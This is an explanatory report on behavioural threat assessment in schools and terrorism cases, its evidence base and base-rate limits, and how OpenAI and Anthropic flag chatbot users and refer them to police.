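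*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 257 adults in Canada and the United States who admitted to having threatened someone. Pathway behaviour, energy bursts and novel aggression were each associated with roughly triple the odds of physical violence after the threat. Participants described their own past behaviour in an online survey, and the violence did not have to be a planned attack. Those who never became violent also reported a fair number of the warning behaviours. Tripling the odds of a rare event still leaves it rare, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 3 in 1,000.

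### A structured tool for terrorism cases

In structured professional judgement, a trained assessor considers a fixed list of factors but makes the final decision without a mechanical score. This is meant to prevent the mistakes assessors may make when they rely only on their own impressions, such as overlooking something or giving too much weight to one striking detail. Amman and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies in which structured judgements of risk were more accurate than unstructured ones.

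One such tool is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which Meloy developed to help investigators decide which possible terrorists need attention first. It combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-standing characteristics, including a personal grievance, an ideology, failure at work or in education, dependence on an online community and a history of criminal violence. The assessor looks for patterns among these 18 factors. Practitioners treat a cluster of pathway behaviour, identification, energy burst and last resort as a sign of high or imminent risk.

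Bowers showed 13 of the 18 indicators, including all four in that cluster. But Amman and colleagues made this assessment years later, with evidence from his trial. Before the attack, nobody had identified him as a threat. He avoided driving past the synagogue in case the tracking device in his leased car gave him away, and the few people who knew him didn't know what he was planning. His hatred was visible mainly online, where he posted 627 times on the social network Gab in the ten months before the attack. The tool could have helped only if somebody had reported him.

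Amman and colleagues, who include the tool's developer, acknowledge that it still needs to be tested in studies that assess people first and then track what they do. Several of its ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a failed career or having no stable relationship, would also fit easily into a profile. Almond and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, the warning behaviours separated terrorist attackers from other suspects better than these characteristics did.

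### Transient and substantive threats in schools

Schools need a quicker method, because students often say violent things they do not mean. Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed a widely used model in which a school team first decides whether a threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or an outburst that the student does not intend to carry out. The team can usually resolve it with an explanation and an apology. A threat is substantive if the student has a continuing intention to hurt someone. If the team is unsure, it treats the threat as substantive.

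Suppose two boys each tell a classmate, "I'm going to kill you", after a basketball game. One calms down and apologises, and witnesses say he and the classmate are friends. The other repeats the threat the next day and has asked his cousin for a knife. Only the second boy has made a substantive threat, although both used the same words. The school would warn the classmate he threatened and that classmate's parents. Because he threatened to kill, the school would also arrange a fuller evaluation of him, involving a mental health professional and the police, and draw up a safety plan.

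### Past attackers or the facts of the case

Reddy and colleagues call threat assessment deductive because it starts from what the student being assessed has said and done. They contrast it with three methods they call inductive, which use information about earlier cases to draw conclusions about a new one. In profiling, the assessor compares the student with past attackers. In guided professional judgement, a form of structured judgement, the assessor often starts from the base rate and adjusts it for known risk factors. Automated systems combine the risk factors using a formula or computer program.

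They argued that guided judgement, though good practice for general aggression, was unsuitable for planned school attacks because nobody had yet established the risk factors for such attacks. They also feared that people would trust a computer's decision over their own knowledge of a student. In one experiment they cite, users of an expert system were satisfied with its decisions, and only one noticed that the decisions were fundamentally flawed.

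Investigators assessing a threat also need some knowledge of past cases to know which facts matter, so the contrast is less sharp than the two labels suggest. They ask whether a student admires the Columbine killers because earlier attackers did, and the Secret Service's ten questions came partly from its study of assassins. But they use past cases to decide what to ask, and base their conclusion on what this person has done.

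Threat assessment has also moved closer to structured professional judgement, one of the methods that Reddy and colleagues rejected in 2001. Meloy and O'Toole presented the warning behaviours as a way to turn threat assessment into this method. The change need not contradict the earlier objection, which was mainly that the necessary research did not exist, because some of that research now exists.

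### Prevention and prediction

The National Threat Assessment Center says that threat assessment "is not prediction", but Fein and Vossekuil wrote that an investigation is at least partly an effort to predict specific violence. They meant predicting that a particular person might attack a particular target under certain circumstances. Investigators have to make such estimates to decide whom to monitor and whose case to close.

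A conditional prediction is useful because the investigator may be able to change the conditions. If the man who lost his job seems most likely to attack after a failed appeal, the investigator can ask the man's brother to stay with him on the day of the decision, refer the man to a counsellor and warn his former boss. The investigator can do this without being certain that the man would otherwise attack.

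If the day passes quietly, nobody can tell whether the plan worked or was never needed. Meloy calls this the paradox of threat assessment.

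## Does threat assessment work, and does it avoid the base-rate problem?

Schools that use threat assessment suspend fewer of the students who make threats and offer more of them counselling. This is the best-supported finding about the method, and it comes mostly from research on the model that Dewey Cornell and colleagues developed in Virginia. Nobody has shown that threat assessment reduces school shootings or other targeted violence, and attacks are so rare that a convincing test may be impossible.

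### Trials and field studies in Virginia

Many American schools have had zero-tolerance policies, suspending any student who makes a threat, however empty. Cornell's team designed their model as an alternative. In two early field tests, school teams used it to resolve about 400 threats without violence. The tests had no comparison schools, so they mainly showed that school staff could use the model.

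*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes a later randomised trial. A district with 40 schools let the researchers choose 20 at random for immediate training, while the other 20 waited a year. During that year, staff learned of threats by 100 students in the trained schools and 101 in the others.

| Response to the student | Trained schools | Untrained schools |
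|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Meeting with parents | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Because the researchers chose at random which schools received the training, the training probably caused these differences. But every row in the table measures what adults did, and adults using the model are supposed to counsel more and suspend less. Schools identified only seven students who carried out their threats, so the researchers did not compare violence between the two groups.

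Larger studies found similar results but are less reliable, because schools chose for themselves whether to adopt the model. In 2010–11, the 971 Virginia schools that used it gave 19 per cent fewer long-term suspensions than the 824 that did not. Some of the schools that adopted it may already have been moving away from suspension.

Since 2014, Virginia has required every public school to have a threat assessment team. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) analysed the cases of 1,865 students who threatened other people in the 2014–15 school year. In 97 per cent of cases, the school knew of no attempt to carry out the threat. Schools reported averting 49 attempted batteries or stabbings. Students carried out 13 threats, mostly by fighting or assaulting someone. One student stabbed another with a pen, but nobody was seriously injured.

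Cornell and Maeng caution that these figures do not show that the assessments prevented violence. Many of the threats were not serious and might not have been carried out even without an assessment. The teams classified about two-thirds of them as transient or low risk.

Much of the other research is weaker. Joshua Hendrix of the research institute RTI International reviewed 32 studies of threat assessment in schools for a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *K-12 Behavioral Threat Assessment Efficacy and Implementation Evaluation Research* (2024). Half of the studies collected data at only one point in time and had no comparison group, and only two had the main features of a randomised trial. More than half were about Cornell's model, and more than half took place in Virginia. Cornell discloses that he is the model's main developer.

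*The State of Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management in K–12 Public Schools* (Diliberti, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,746 school principals, who generally believed that threat assessment made their schools safer. The Secret Service, which promotes the method, sponsored the survey and helped write the report. Fewer than half of the schools train their teams every year, and about half have no formal policy or standard procedure, so good results from trained schools in Virginia may not apply elsewhere.

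*School team fidelity in behavioral threat assessment* (2026) covers 314 schools that use Cornell's model. It found that teams that followed the model more closely suspended and excluded fewer students and were more likely to believe they could prevent violence. The suspensions were measured, but the finding about preventing violence rests on the teams' own opinion.

### Why a fall in shootings is so hard to show

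WestEd's *School-Based Behavioral Threat Assessment* (2026), a brief for school leaders, concludes that identifying students early and intervening can help prevent targeted violence. That may well be true, but Cornell told the National Academies workshop that his research could not prove the model prevents shootings, because proving it would require an enormous sample.

The Secret Service's second school study covered 41 attacks in ten years, or about four a year, and the United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. By a rough calculation, there would be about one attack every 600 years across the 40 schools in the Virginia trial.

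Suppose that researchers could randomly assign threat assessment to half of all American schools, and that it halved the number of attacks there. They would expect two attacks a year in the schools without it and one in the schools with it. If d is the total number of attacks during the experiment, the expected difference between the two groups is d/3. Chance makes that difference vary, with a standard deviation of about √d. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance, the researchers need an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations:

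d/3 = 2.8 × √d, so d ≈ 71

At three attacks a year, the experiment would take almost 24 years.

It is also too late to run that study. Diliberti and colleagues found that virtually every public school now has a threat assessment team or something similar, whereas fewer than half did a decade earlier. Comparing the years before and after schools adopted teams would not show whether the teams work either. Sonali Rajan of Columbia University told the workshop that gun violence in schools rose after the Covid-19 pandemic, when many schools were setting up their teams. The rise may have had other causes, and it might have been larger without the teams.

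In *Can threat assessment help police prevent mass public shootings?*, Capellan and Lewandowski (2019) examined how well threat assessment would have identified the shooters in 278 mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2016, including from threats they made and plans they leaked beforehand. This design can estimate how many shooters gave the police something to investigate, but not how many harmless people made similar threats or whether the police would have judged the shooters correctly and stopped them.

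### Attackers compared with other people who caused concern

Some researchers have tested the narrower claim that warning behaviours are more common among attackers than among other people who worry the authorities. In *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern*, Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues compared nine German school shooters with 31 other students. Five warning behaviours, including pathway behaviour, were significantly more common among the shooters.

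Almond and colleagues report that all nine shooters showed at least four of the eight warning behaviours. But with such a small sample, up to 28 per cent of school shooters in general could still show fewer, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

Almond and colleagues also conducted their own, larger survey of people who had made threats. The 133 participants who later became violent reported an average of 5.3 warning behaviours, compared with 2.1 for the 124 who did not. Pathway behaviour was present in 68 per cent of the violent group and 19 per cent of the non-violent group, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Direct threats to the target hardly distinguished the groups, as they were present in 83 per cent of the violent group and 73 per cent of the non-violent group.

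A participant who reported pathway behaviour had an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the violent group, but the figure is this high largely because about half of all participants became violent.

Tools for terrorism cases have produced better figures. Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, reviewed studies of TRAP-18 and of LATERAN-IT, a German tool for Islamist attacks. The developers of LATERAN-IT compared the prosecution files of 48 people who had planned or carried out an attack with those of 52 suspects who turned out to be innocent. They counted many kinds of behaviour that can reveal a plan, and found an average of 12 signs per attacker and three per innocent suspect. They then chose 16 criteria from these behaviours.

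| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP-18, all 18 factors | 65% | 95% | 13 |
| TRAP-18, the eight warning behaviours, weighted | 80% | 93% | 11 |
| LATERAN-IT | 85% | 90% | 8.5 |

A later study of LATERAN-IT confirmed its results on new cases. Adding the ten longer-standing characteristics in TRAP-18, such as a failed career, lowered the tool's sensitivity from 80 to 65 per cent and raised its specificity only slightly. This is some evidence that recent behaviour is a better guide than biography.

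These figures probably overstate the tools' accuracy. Almond and colleagues point out that researchers who already know how a case ended may interpret the evidence to fit that outcome. Police also tend to investigate a confirmed attacker more thoroughly than a suspect they soon clear, so the attacker's file is likely to contain more warning signs. Assessors of new cases don't know the outcome and don't have the fuller file that follows an attack.

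The results also vary between studies. Almond and colleagues cite two studies of extremists, one German and one American. Energy bursts and novel aggression were associated with violence in one study and with its absence in the other.

### Is a list of warning behaviours a profile?

An assessor who checks a person for the eight warning behaviours seems to be comparing them with past attackers, which Reddy and colleagues objected to in profiling. Researchers drew the list from studies of attackers, and Almond and colleagues advise assessors to rate the risk higher when a person shows more of the behaviours. Yet many people who show some of them never attack anyone. The vast majority of people who threaten a school shooting do not carry it out, according to Psychiatric Times (2025).

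Defenders of threat assessment can reply that planning an attack is much better evidence than age, unemployment or belief. In interviews with 129 former radicals and extremists, cited by Bastiaens and colleagues, 87 per cent of those who had used violence supported it, as did 76 per cent of those who had never used it. Support for violence therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The ratios for the terrorism tools, which rely largely on signs of planning, are around ten times as high.

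That makes the list more accurate than a profile of beliefs or personal traits, but the same arithmetic applies to it. If threat assessment avoids the base-rate problem, it must be because of how assessors use the list. They start with people who have already caused concern, gather new evidence about them, and often respond with help or monitoring.

### Starting with people who have come to notice

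Attackers are more common among people whom someone has reported than in the general population. The table applies LATERAN-IT's sensitivity and specificity to four groups. The base rates in the middle two rows are invented.

| Group | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| The cases used to develop the tool | 48% | 89% |
| Suspects under serious investigation | 5% | 31% |
| People whom someone has reported | 0.1% | 0.8% |
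| The whole population | 1 in a million | 1 in 118,000 |

A higher base rate therefore makes a large difference, but schools may still be working near the bottom of the table. Maeng, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *How do schools support students after a behavioral threat assessment?*, studied 23,134 Florida students who received a threat assessment in a single school year. About four students attack American schools in a typical year. Even if all of them had been in this group, only about one in 5,800 of those assessed would have been an attacker. That is about 2,000 times the rate among the country's 50 million students, but a tool as good as LATERAN-IT would still be wrong about more than 99 per cent of the students it flagged as future attackers.

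The base rate is much higher for ordinary violence. In the Virginia cases, 62 of the 1,865 students, or about 3 per cent, carried out a threat or tried to. School teams may therefore be reasonably good at anticipating fights without being able to identify a future school shooter.

Waiting for people to come to the authorities' attention also means missing some threats. Cornell and Lovegrove cite a survey of 3,756 high school students in which 12 per cent recalled being threatened at school in the past 30 days. Only 26 per cent of those threats reached the school authorities.

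### Gathering new evidence

An investigation can uncover facts that nobody knew when the case began. If a student starts with a 1 in 5,800 chance of being an attacker, the assessor needs new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 640 to raise that chance to 1 in 10. No checklist in these studies has a ratio close to that. But the assessor might find a map of the school with the exits marked and learn that the student has tried to buy a gun. Very few harmless students would have done both. The assessor might instead find an innocent explanation and close the case.

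In principle this is the best answer to the base-rate problem, but it depends on the investigator finding such evidence and interpreting it fairly. Reid Meloy told the National Academies workshop that assessors are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. For example, an assessor who suspects a student may read an ambiguous drawing as a plan of attack.

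Researchers have hardly tested how accurate full investigations are. Almond and colleagues note a lack of studies that record warning behaviours from the time of a threat and then follow the person. The limited evidence from Virginia is rather discouraging, since only 16 of the 62 attempts followed threats that teams had placed in their highest category. The teams did not necessarily dismiss 46 dangerous students, because most attempts were fairly minor and teams may have put some of the other threats in a lower but still serious category.

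A later Virginia survey counted 18 threats that students tried to carry out, among 8,683 threats against other people over two years. It could not answer the question, because it asked schools about attempts only when the team had at some point placed the threat in the highest category. If a team had judged a student harmless and the student then attacked someone, the survey would have left the case out.

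### Responding with help

A false positive does less damage if the response is a conversation with a counsellor, so a school can reasonably offer that conversation even when the chance of an attack is very low. The randomised trial supports part of this argument, since trained schools offered counselling to more than twice the share of students that control schools did.

But schools also punish many of the students they assess. In the Virginia cases from 2014–15, schools referred 32 per cent of students for counselling at school and 19 per cent for a mental health assessment, but they disciplined 71 per cent and suspended 43 per cent from school. In the survey by Diliberti and colleagues, more than three-quarters of principals said they rarely or never suspended or expelled students referred to the team. Schools may have become less punitive in the decade between the Virginia cases and the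 survey, or principals may have understated how often they suspend or expel students.

A school may suspend a boy for terrifying a classmate even if it is certain that he would never have hurt her, so not every suspension results from a mistaken prediction. But missing two weeks of lessons over a bad joke harms a student, so an assessor cannot treat suspension as a harmless precaution.

Counselling may help a student who is being bullied or whose parents are divorcing, whether or not the student was ever dangerous, but nobody has measured how much counselling reduces the chance of an attack.

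### Using the list on everyone

Reddy and colleagues warned in 2001 that people apply checklists of warning signs as if they were profiles. This could easily happen to the eight warning behaviours. If a principal sends them to every teacher and asks which pupils fit, the school is screening all its pupils without any investigation, instead of starting with someone who has caused concern.

Going by LATERAN-IT's figures, if the tool were used on the whole population, only one in 118,000 of the people it flagged would be an attacker. This is too pessimistic, because the tool's specificity was measured on innocent people who had behaved suspiciously enough to attract police attention, and most ordinary people would show fewer signs. But even if the tool flagged only one harmless person in 10,000, more than 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong, as in the earlier example of a billion users.

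Investigators could then look into everyone flagged, but there would have to be enough of them, and they would need more evidence than the list had already used. The argument that assessors mostly offer help is stronger, because some kinds of help are harmless enough to give to anybody. At the workshop, Catherine Bradshaw of the University of Virginia described a model in which schools give basic support to every student and more intensive support only to some. Schools don't need a list of warning behaviours to decide who gets the basic support.

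MHS, which publishes TRAP-18, also says the tool is unsuitable for automatic use. On its *TRAP-18* page, MHS says users should not count the indicators to determine a level of risk. Researchers who report sensitivity and specificity for the tool's overall score are therefore evaluating a use that MHS advises against.

Britain's Prevent programme is close to screening by warning signs. Since 2015, schools and other public bodies have had a legal duty to report people who seem to be on a path to radicalisation. Bastiaens and colleagues write that only 5 per cent of those referred in 2016 and 2017 needed support from Channel, the programme's intervention scheme. They attribute the low figure to vague signs and a focus on belief, and argue that signs of attack planning would work better. Signs of planning are more specific, but the studies they review tested them on suspects and convicted offenders,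 and teachers watching a whole school would have far less information. Bastiaens and colleagues also warn against extending surveillance to everyone who makes a vague threat.

### Arrests and exclusion from school

Fortune reported that police have arrested children over jokes flagged by school monitoring software. In Virginia, about 5 per cent of the students assessed for threatening others in 2014–15 faced criminal charges, police arrested 1 per cent, and fewer than 1 per cent went to juvenile detention. Roughly 90 students faced charges but only 62 attempted or carried out a threat, so at least a couple of dozen were charged although the school knew of no attempt. Some of them may have brought a weapon to school or committed a crime by making the threat itself.

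Cornell argues that threat assessment prevents arrests, because without a structured process many students who make non-serious threats would end up in custody. Cornell and Maeng found that schools using his model took less law enforcement action than schools following the state's general guidelines, after adjusting for differences between schools and students. In the national survey, 80 per cent of principals said that students referred to the team were rarely or never arrested or prosecuted. The randomised trial did not examine arrests, so the evidence for fewer arrests is weaker than the evidence for fewer suspensions.

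Teams can also expose private information. Virginia extended threat assessment to students who threaten to harm themselves, and every team includes a police officer. Counsellors worried that they would have to tell the officer what a suicidal student had told them in confidence. Cornell and Maeng recommended that the state separate suicide assessment from threat assessment.

Sarah Goodrum, who studied a shooting at Arapahoe High School in Colorado, told the workshop that staff who do not know that a student was assessed earlier are less able to recognise new signs of trouble. But Christina Chester, who oversees threat assessment in a Maryland school district, said that restricting access to assessment records can protect a student from stigma.

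### Unequal treatment

Black students are more likely than others to undergo a threat assessment. In the Florida districts covered by NCJA's *Florida School Threat Assessments Widely Successful, Study Finds*, they made up about 21 per cent of enrolment but 37 per cent of referrals, so they were about 2.2 times as likely to be referred as other students. Cornell and Maeng also found a higher referral rate for Black students in Virginia. Referral figures alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from students' behaviour and how much from adults' choices about whom to report.

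Studies disagree about whether discipline after a threat assessment differs by race. *Racial/ethnic parity in disciplinary consequences using student threat assessment* examined 1,836 Virginia students and found no racial disparities in out-of-school suspensions, school transfers or legal action. NCJA reports that in Florida, Black and Hispanic students were more likely to be suspended or change schools. But Cornell, who co-wrote that research, told the 2024 workshop that the Florida studies had found little or no disparity in discipline.

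If schools assess Black students at 2.2 times the rate of others, they will also suspend them through this process at 2.2 times the rate, even if they suspend the same 43 per cent of assessed students of every race. The fair comparison is with what schools would otherwise do, and zero tolerance may be worse. In the randomised trial, the fall in long-term suspensions did not differ significantly between Black and white students, but only 48 students were white, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

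Students in special education were about three times as likely as others to make the threats that Virginia schools assessed. In Hendrix's review, several studies found similar outcomes for special and general education students, but others found that schools were more likely to suspend special education students or classify their threats as serious. One possible reason, according to Meghan Whittaker of the US Department of Education, is that threat assessment systems often flag low attendance, past behaviour problems and being bullied, all of which are more common among disabled children.

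Autism raises a similar difficulty, because many autistic children have intense interests and find social situations hard to read. Frank Straub of the organisation Safe and Sound Schools advised assessors to treat autism as context rather than as a cause of violence. The warning behaviour called fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause. A boy who has talked about tanks since he was six might seem to show it, but his parents could tell the assessor that he talks about tanks no more than he ever did.

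## How do AI companies flag users and report them to the police now?

OpenAI and Anthropic reported users to the authorities in 2026 over what those users had typed to a chatbot. At each company, software flags worrying conversations and employees read them before anyone contacts the police. OpenAI has described its process in some detail in a letter to the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and in a public statement in April 2026. It has not published how often its referrals turn out to be right.

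### From a flag to a referral

Automated systems first analyse what users write and how they behave. According to OpenAI, these include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Hash-matching works only on material already catalogued, so OpenAI probably relies mainly on classifiers and reasoning models to spot a newly written plan. Other people can also report a user, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page.

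A trained reviewer then reads the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, decide that the user has broken the rules, or escalate it for closer examination.

If the offence is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. It does not report most bans for violent content to anyone outside the company. The user can appeal, and OpenAI restores the account if the appeal succeeds. A mistaken report to the police is harder to undo, because officers may already have read it or acted on it.

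OpenAI staff investigate a limited number of cases more thoroughly, using "structured criteria" to assess the overall level of risk. This sounds like structured professional judgement, the method behind tools such as TRAP-18. But OpenAI's statement does not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether they resemble the warning behaviours that researchers have studied.

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Until OpenAI notifies the police, the process it describes relies on what it can see in its own systems. Nobody interviews the user's relatives or checks whether the user owns a gun, as a threat assessor would, unless the police take up the case.

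### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy. Staff considered referring her to the police but concluded that the interactions did not warrant it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

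On 10 February 2026, almost eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life. She was 18, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed. A ban that fails in this way may be worse for prevention than no ban, because the company stops watching the account it knows about while the person continues on another.

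How much ChatGPT contributed to the attack is disputed. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. This could be true even if reviewers saw no imminent planning in June 2025, since she may have done the planning later or on the second account, or the reviewers may have misread what they saw. O'Leary's letter does not describe what either account contained, so it cannot settle the question.

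CP24 reports that the police had been in contact with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act, which allows officers to take a person for a medical examination. OpenAI's reviewers, who had her conversations, probably knew nothing of this history, and the police had not seen the conversations. An officer with both the history and the conversations would have had much better grounds for concern.

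No one can know whether a referral would have saved the victims. The earlier contacts with the police had not prevented the attack, and in Finland officers questioned Matti Saari the day before he killed ten people. But a report in June 2025 would have given the police almost eight months to investigate, compared with one day in Saari's case.

In this case, the software picked out a future mass killer from hundreds of millions of users, which is a good result for a detector of rare events. The process failed later, when people had to decide which flagged users were dangerous enough to report.

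### The threshold for telling the police

OpenAI's earlier published policy, which CP24 quotes, was that it might refer a case to police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had begun refining its criteria several months earlier, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the newer criteria, reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of planned violence. She said that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

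Research on attackers supports the change. The Secret Service found that few of the mass attackers who threatened their eventual target said where or when they would attack. Someone might ask a chatbot about ammunition and mention the target only to a friend, or to nobody. A company that waited for all three details would miss many of these people.

The imminence requirement is harder to reconcile with that research. Assassins usually took weeks, months or even years to prepare, and Van Rootselaar attacked almost eight months after OpenAI closed her account. If "imminent" means within days, the June 2025 account would still not meet the requirement. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer it, so the company must be using the word more loosely. Its published wording barely indicates how loosely.

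Her assurance is also easy to give in hindsight. Reviewers who know that a user went on to kill eight people will naturally see danger in that user's old conversations. It would be more informative to know how many other accounts OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025, and how many of those it would report to the police under the newer criteria. Most people would probably accept 20 extra referrals, but the police could not properly investigate 20,000, and almost all of those would concern people who never attacked anyone.

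If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 2026, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might have found this one before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any such search. She promised to periodically review the thresholds at which the automated systems flag possible violence, to get better at catching banned users who return, and to set up a direct point of contact with the Canadian police.

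### Darren Zhou and his former girlfriend

In Florida, a referral from OpenAI led the police to a man who was already harassing the woman he had threatened. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. At first he described the woman's hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and killing himself afterwards. The fullest account is a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

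Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* quotes the man as writing, "I will kill her by the end of this month." According to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, he also described a plan to wait for her in a sports centre car park and shoot her if she rejected him.

OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of his messages, which by then also included threats against the woman's family. An officer who read the messages saw signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

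The police then visited the woman, who was 21, which reviewers at OpenAI could not do. She told them that Zhou had been jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person. He had since pursued her with calls and messages from app-generated numbers, and she had kept screenshots. The police arrested him that month.

In mid-August, Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a mobile phone. He could have received up to 25 years in prison. Under a plea agreement, the court withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring.

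This case was much easier to judge than most because Zhou had a particular person in mind, knew where to find her and gave a date. Meloy and O'Toole also found that threats to a former partner predict violence better than threats to a stranger. Even OpenAI's old threshold would probably have covered this case.

The referral was justified, because the police found a woman who was being stalked and needed protection. But this doesn't mean Zhou would have killed her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, while his lawyer said he didn't own any guns, according to 박. If the lawyer was right, Zhou was less able to carry out the plan than his messages suggested.

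The case also shows that warnings can take a long time to reach police. Asia Business Daily dates the threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March, but the sheriff's office didn't receive the messages until May. The delay may have occurred at OpenAI, the FBI or both.

凤凰网 adds that the officer saw only Zhou's side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. A lawyer in Brazil has also objected to the practice of sharing only the user's messages. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt.

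The missing replies might show that the user and the chatbot were writing a crime story together, or that the chatbot tried to calm the user down and the user kept returning to the plan. Without them, an investigator has less context than the reviewer who referred the conversation.

### Anthropic's report to the police

In autumn 2026, Anthropic reported a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, to the local police after she allegedly told its chatbot Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. As at OpenAI, software had flagged the conversation and an employee had read it. Wilkins reports that Anthropic judged the threat credible and that the police arrested her. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a serious crime in Florida.

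The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary". That does not rule out a threat, since some of the assassins Fein and Vossekuil studied revealed their intentions in diaries. People write more frankly when they think nobody is reading, so a chatbot may receive evidence of a planned attack that never reaches a friend or relative. It will also receive many violent fantasies from people who don't intend to act on them and would never have said them aloud.

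Her arrest does not establish whether the referral was accurate. In Florida a written threat can itself be a crime, so the police can arrest someone for making one without showing that the person is dangerous.

### The people who read the chats

Whether these processes work depends on how many conversations reach the reviewers and how quickly they can read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. CP24 quotes an earlier OpenAI description of "a small team" authorized to ban accounts.

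A rough calculation suggests why a small team would struggle. If the software flagged one in a million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries, reviewers would receive 2,500 cases a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 90 full-time reviewers. If the software flagged one in 100,000, it would take nearly 900.

When reviewers fall behind, a company can hire more of them, let the queue grow or flag fewer conversations. A growing queue is especially harmful when a threat includes a date. If Zhou's first explicit threat had waited three weeks for review, his deadline might have passed before anyone at OpenAI read the threat. Flagging fewer conversations shortens the queue, but reviewers then never see some that should have led to a referral.

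Reviewers who are short of time may also read less of the surrounding conversation, and so miss the context they are there to notice.

### Responses that do not involve the police

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several milder measures that do not require a report to the police. The measures include ending chats in which a user seems fixated on violence and pausing accounts when this happens repeatedly. If a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will also become more cautious with information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not define those signs and that OpenAI says it is still working out how to recognise them reliably.

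This comes close to a user-risk classifier. Two adults who ask how to clean a rifle might get different answers, one full and one guarded, because of what each said the day before. A mistake has small consequences, however. A harmless hunter who got a guarded answer because he had been ranting about his neighbour would have to look in the rifle's manual instead. By the threshold rule, guarded answers can therefore be worthwhile even if nearly everyone who gets one is harmless.

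Deciding when to end a chat over fixation may be harder. Threat assessors worry when a preoccupation is growing, and a single long chat about a murder can show only that it exists. The software would have to compare conversations over weeks or months, and even then it would cover only what the user does with ChatGPT.

Other measures avoid the problem because they do not try to identify dangerous users. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including how the attackers obtained their weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests they intend violence. These limits will inconvenience some historians and young sport shooters, but they do not label anyone a possible attacker.

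Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates their child's account for violating its rules on violence, if the parent's and child's accounts are linked. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house and can talk to the child that evening.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

The figure of more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 comes from the same October announcement. OpenAI did not say how many led to an arrest, which countries they concerned or how the total compared with earlier quarters. According to Rijo, OpenAI said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

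The Brazilian case cannot be one of those 200. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have been detained around 20 June, and OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began. His case may show that a referral can lead to an arrest, but it is not evidence about those 200.

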